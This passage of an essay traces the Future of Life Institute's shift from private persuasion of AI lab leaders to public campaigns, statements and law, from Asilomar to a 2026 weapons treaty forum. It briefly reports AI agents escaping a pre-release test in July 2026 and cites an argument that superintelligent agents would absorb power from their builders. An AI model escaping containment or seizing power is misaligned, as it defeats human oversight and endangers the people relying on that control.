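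The dates show that Asilomar could have had some influence on the OECD's AI principles. The OECD held its first forum on AI in 2016, before Asilomar, but its expert group worked on the principles from 2018 to February 2019, according to the OECD's timeline. The Berkman Klein Center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019) records that forty-two countries adopted them on 22 May 2019.

Some of the drafters must also have known the Asilomar Principles well. The OECD's list of the group's members includes nobody from FLI, but it does include Verity Harding of DeepMind and Jack Clark of OpenAI, who had both been at Asilomar. Two other members, Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, spoke at FLI's next conference, in January 2019, while the group was still at work.

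The wording gives the claim less support. The OECD's five principles for trustworthy AI cover inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. Some of this overlaps with the Asilomar list, but FLI had compiled that list partly from earlier guidelines, which the OECD's experts could also have used. Ideas more distinctive to the Asilomar list would be better evidence of influence, but the OECD's five principles don't include avoiding races between developers, controlling self-improving systems or sharing the benefits of superintelligence. The Asilomar Principles may have encouraged the OECD to write a list, but they probably had little effect on its contents.

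The OECD's drafting was also more open to outsiders. OECD (2024) describes a group of more than 50 experts from governments, industry, civil society and trade unions. OECD recommendations are not legally binding either, but governments adopt them and can ask each other about progress. When FLI wanted a "legal precedent" for safety rules in 2023, it cited the OECD's principles rather than its own.

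### Puerto Rico again

FLI returned to Puerto Rico in January 2019 for a conference on AGI. It still promised speakers discretion, but the programme in *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019) shows that the organisers had become more interested in rules. The legal session in 2015 had dealt with near-term questions such as liability. In 2019, after a similar panel at the pre-conference workshop, a panel on the last morning discussed what "laws, regulations, institutions, and agreement" the world needed for AGI. Participants then voted on which actions should come first.

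They also debated whether anyone should build superintelligence at all, a question the Asilomar Principles had not raised. Principle 23 only sets conditions for building it.

Researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI spoke, as did two people from the Chinese company Tencent, which was progress for a group that had hardly any Chinese contacts at Asilomar. The Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019) lists Daniela Amodei, then a manager at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic. But Hassabis, Musk, Altman and Sutskever are not on the programme. They may have come without speaking, or FLI may not have asked them. Hassabis and Musk had been among the main attractions of the two earlier conferences, but FLI could no longer count on a private meeting to bring the most powerful people in AI onto the same stage.

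### The six-month pause

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose it if the developers could not arrange it quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, with independent auditors to check compliance. Such rules would have supplied the common standard that Principle 5 needed.

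The signers also held OpenAI to its own recent statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The signers replied, "That point is now." At Puerto Rico, FLI had asked the companies for their support without asking them to account for their promises.

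Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signers, including Musk and Emad Mostaque, head of the image-generation company Stability AI. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei did not sign. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). Musk had less to lose than they did because he had just incorporated xAI, which had no model near GPT-4's level. A pause would have stopped his competitors and given him time to catch up.

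No lab paused. Six months later Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said his main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, because many were anxious about AI but afraid of looking like "Luddite scaremongers". His account is believable because he held the first Puerto Rico conference for the same reason, although people can easily redefine their goals after failing to get what they asked for. He had first tried to end the taboo among researchers, and now wanted to end it among politicians and the public. He pointed to the Senate hearings that followed the letter as a sign of success.

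Some safety advocates came to regret the letter because opponents could use it to dismiss anyone worried about AI as someone who had wanted to halt all AI development in 2023.

The letter also did worse than the Asilomar Principles in California. In May 2023 a resolution called AJR 6 copied most of the letter, including the words "We agree. That point is now", and urged the federal government to impose the moratorium. It went to a committee a week after its introduction and got no further (California Legislature, *AJR 6*, 2023). Three months later the same Assembly approved the principles with no votes against. Neither resolution could have bound a company, but AJR 6 at least asked for a measure that would have affected companies.

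### A sentence the chief executives could sign

On 30 May 2023 another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. Its signers said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. They included Altman, Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Sutskever, Russell and Hinton, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Neither Musk nor any leader from Meta had signed.

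The statement made a far more frightening claim than anything in the Asilomar Principles, but it was easy to sign because it committed signatories to nothing. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Fortune that with a longer text "people might object to small details". He left out policies, hoping readers would think about which ones might work. Meyer wrote, more cynically, that the statement made the technology sound powerful while avoiding any action that could limit the companies' options. Both explanations are probably right. Hendrycks needed rivals to agree, and the chief executives could agree on the danger without giving anything up. The 90% rule at Asilomar had worked in much the same way.

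The Center for AI Safety said it wanted its statement to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Unlike the talks at FLI's private conferences, the statement was public, so anyone could see that three competing chief executives had signed it. Within six weeks, California Assembly staff quoted it in their analysis of ACR 96. After that, politicians could raise the subject without worrying that the industry's leaders would call it science fiction.

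### From a pause to a prohibition

FLI asked for much more on 22 October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in".

The 2025 statement goes well beyond Principle 23, which nearly every lab leader can believe his own work satisfies. Under the statement, a lab's good intentions do not matter, because scientists and the public have to agree first. But the statement is short and leaves some of the old problems unsolved. It does not specify how large a majority of scientists makes a consensus, or how to measure public buy-in.

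| Text | What the signers asked for | Lab leaders who signed | Lab leaders who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems beyond GPT-4 | Musk, Mostaque | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei |
| Center for AI Safety's statement, May 2023 | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction, with no particular policy | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Sutskever | Musk, Meta's leaders |
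| FLI's statement, October 2025 | A prohibition on superintelligence until scientists and the public agree | Mostaque, Peng Zhang | Altman, Hassabis, Musk, Amodei |

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) no longer looked mainly to computer scientists for support. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, describes the signatories as a mixture of scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders. Almost 65,000 people had signed when FLI sent its newsletter about the launch, and the total has since passed 134,000. The executives FLI singled out in the newsletter were Mostaque and Peng Zhang, neither of whom ran one of the leading American labs.

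The blog post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* urges the company heads who had not signed to do so. Musk and Hassabis had said they would slow down if they could, and Amodei had said he wished for more time. The post calls their belief that companies could never coordinate "awfully convenient", and urges employees to pressure them. The criticism is partly fair, since signing a public call for rules can make coordination more likely. But a chief executive can want everyone to go more slowly without wanting a ban, and by signing, Altman, Hassabis and Musk would have been asking governments to outlaw something their own companies were trying to build.

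### What the organisers concluded

Tegmark gave Albergotti a comparison that explains why he stopped relying on lab leaders' goodwill. He described companies driving at full speed towards a cliff in thick fog because there is a lot of money near the edge. Many of the drivers think whoever gets there first will be powerful enough to stop the others. If this is right, persuading one lab leader to slow down achieves little, because the others will carry on.

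Tegmark wanted governments to treat AI like medicine, so that companies would have to convince experts that a system was safe before selling it. Albergotti objected that by then the dangerous system would already exist. Tegmark answered that governments also regulate research on dangerous viruses inside the laboratory. When Albergotti replied that viruses may have leaked anyway, Tegmark said this was a reason for stricter rules. Albergotti's first objection looks stronger since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of a model that was not yet on sale, because a law that covered only sales would have come too late. Tallinn had suggested a check that would apply before sale, a limit on the computing power any developer may have, and Tegmark agreed that large data centres were the easiest thing to regulate.

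By May 2024 Tegmark was blaming the race on "corporate profits" (Tegmark, 2024, *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*). His statement of 27 February 2026 on the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic follows from the same view (Future of Life Institute, 2026, *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum*). He praises both Anthropic and OpenAI for opposing weapons that kill without meaningful human control, then argues that people's safety cannot depend on a company's internal policy. He had praised OpenAI too soon, given the terms it accepted from the Pentagon within hours, but the episode supported his main point.

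Tallinn has tried both approaches. He invested in DeepMind and in 2021 led Anthropic's first large funding round, which gave him access to the founders of two leading labs. But after OpenAI's directors failed to remove Altman in November 2023, he said the crisis had shown how fragile voluntary governance was and that the world should not rely on it.

In 2017 Aguirre defended the Asilomar Principles as a way to make developers think about consequences, and in 2018 he called California's endorsement "a historic step". He has since argued, in the study *Control Inversion*, that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to the people who build them. He is still trying to persuade lab leaders, since his argument suggests that even the winner of the race would lose control. Russell similarly went from helping to draft the mild research priorities of 2015 to signing the pause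 letter, the extinction statement and the call for a prohibition.

Besides disappointment, money helps explain why FLI turned to public campaigns and law. In 2015 FLI was a volunteer group that needed Musk's money for its grants. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, who had been at Asilomar, gave it cryptocurrency, which FLI sold for hundreds of millions of dollars. It now has more than 35 full-time staff and can risk annoying the heads of AI companies. ChatGPT also made the public ready to listen to FLI. In 2026 FLI ran a campaign called Protect What's Human, worked with state agencies in Florida on harm from AI companions, and commented on the results of the Senate elections.

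Hardly any of the original participants now argue that private persuasion is enough, but some, most importantly Hassabis, still prefer to begin with voluntary cooperation. Axios reports that the industry would fund the standards body he proposed in July 2026, which would start with voluntary reviews before any binding rules. Companies could start before Congress agreed on anything, but the least careful company could stay out for as long as the reviews remained voluntary. Altman told officials that same month that the government, not any one company, should make decisions about slowing AI.

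Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, has kept working inside the industry as a safety researcher at Google. She signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, and an early copy of the list includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. In 2014, many of them would never have heard AI risk discussed seriously at work. But 267 of the 1,134 signers withheld their names, so quite a few employees still did not feel free to say this openly. The signers also addressed their request to the US government, which suggests they did not expect their own managers to solve the problem.

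### The treaty on autonomous weapons

FLI has wanted international law on autonomous weapons since its open letter of 2015, which Hassabis and Musk signed. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York at which ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a binding treaty to begin that November. FLI lists no AI companies among the other sponsors, which were six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former world leaders.

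The ministers and officials wanted the talks held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

FLI is one of many campaigners for a treaty. Governments agreed in 2013 to discuss these weapons, before FLI existed, and other groups had been working on the issue longer. Even if negotiators produce a binding text, it will apply only to countries that join.
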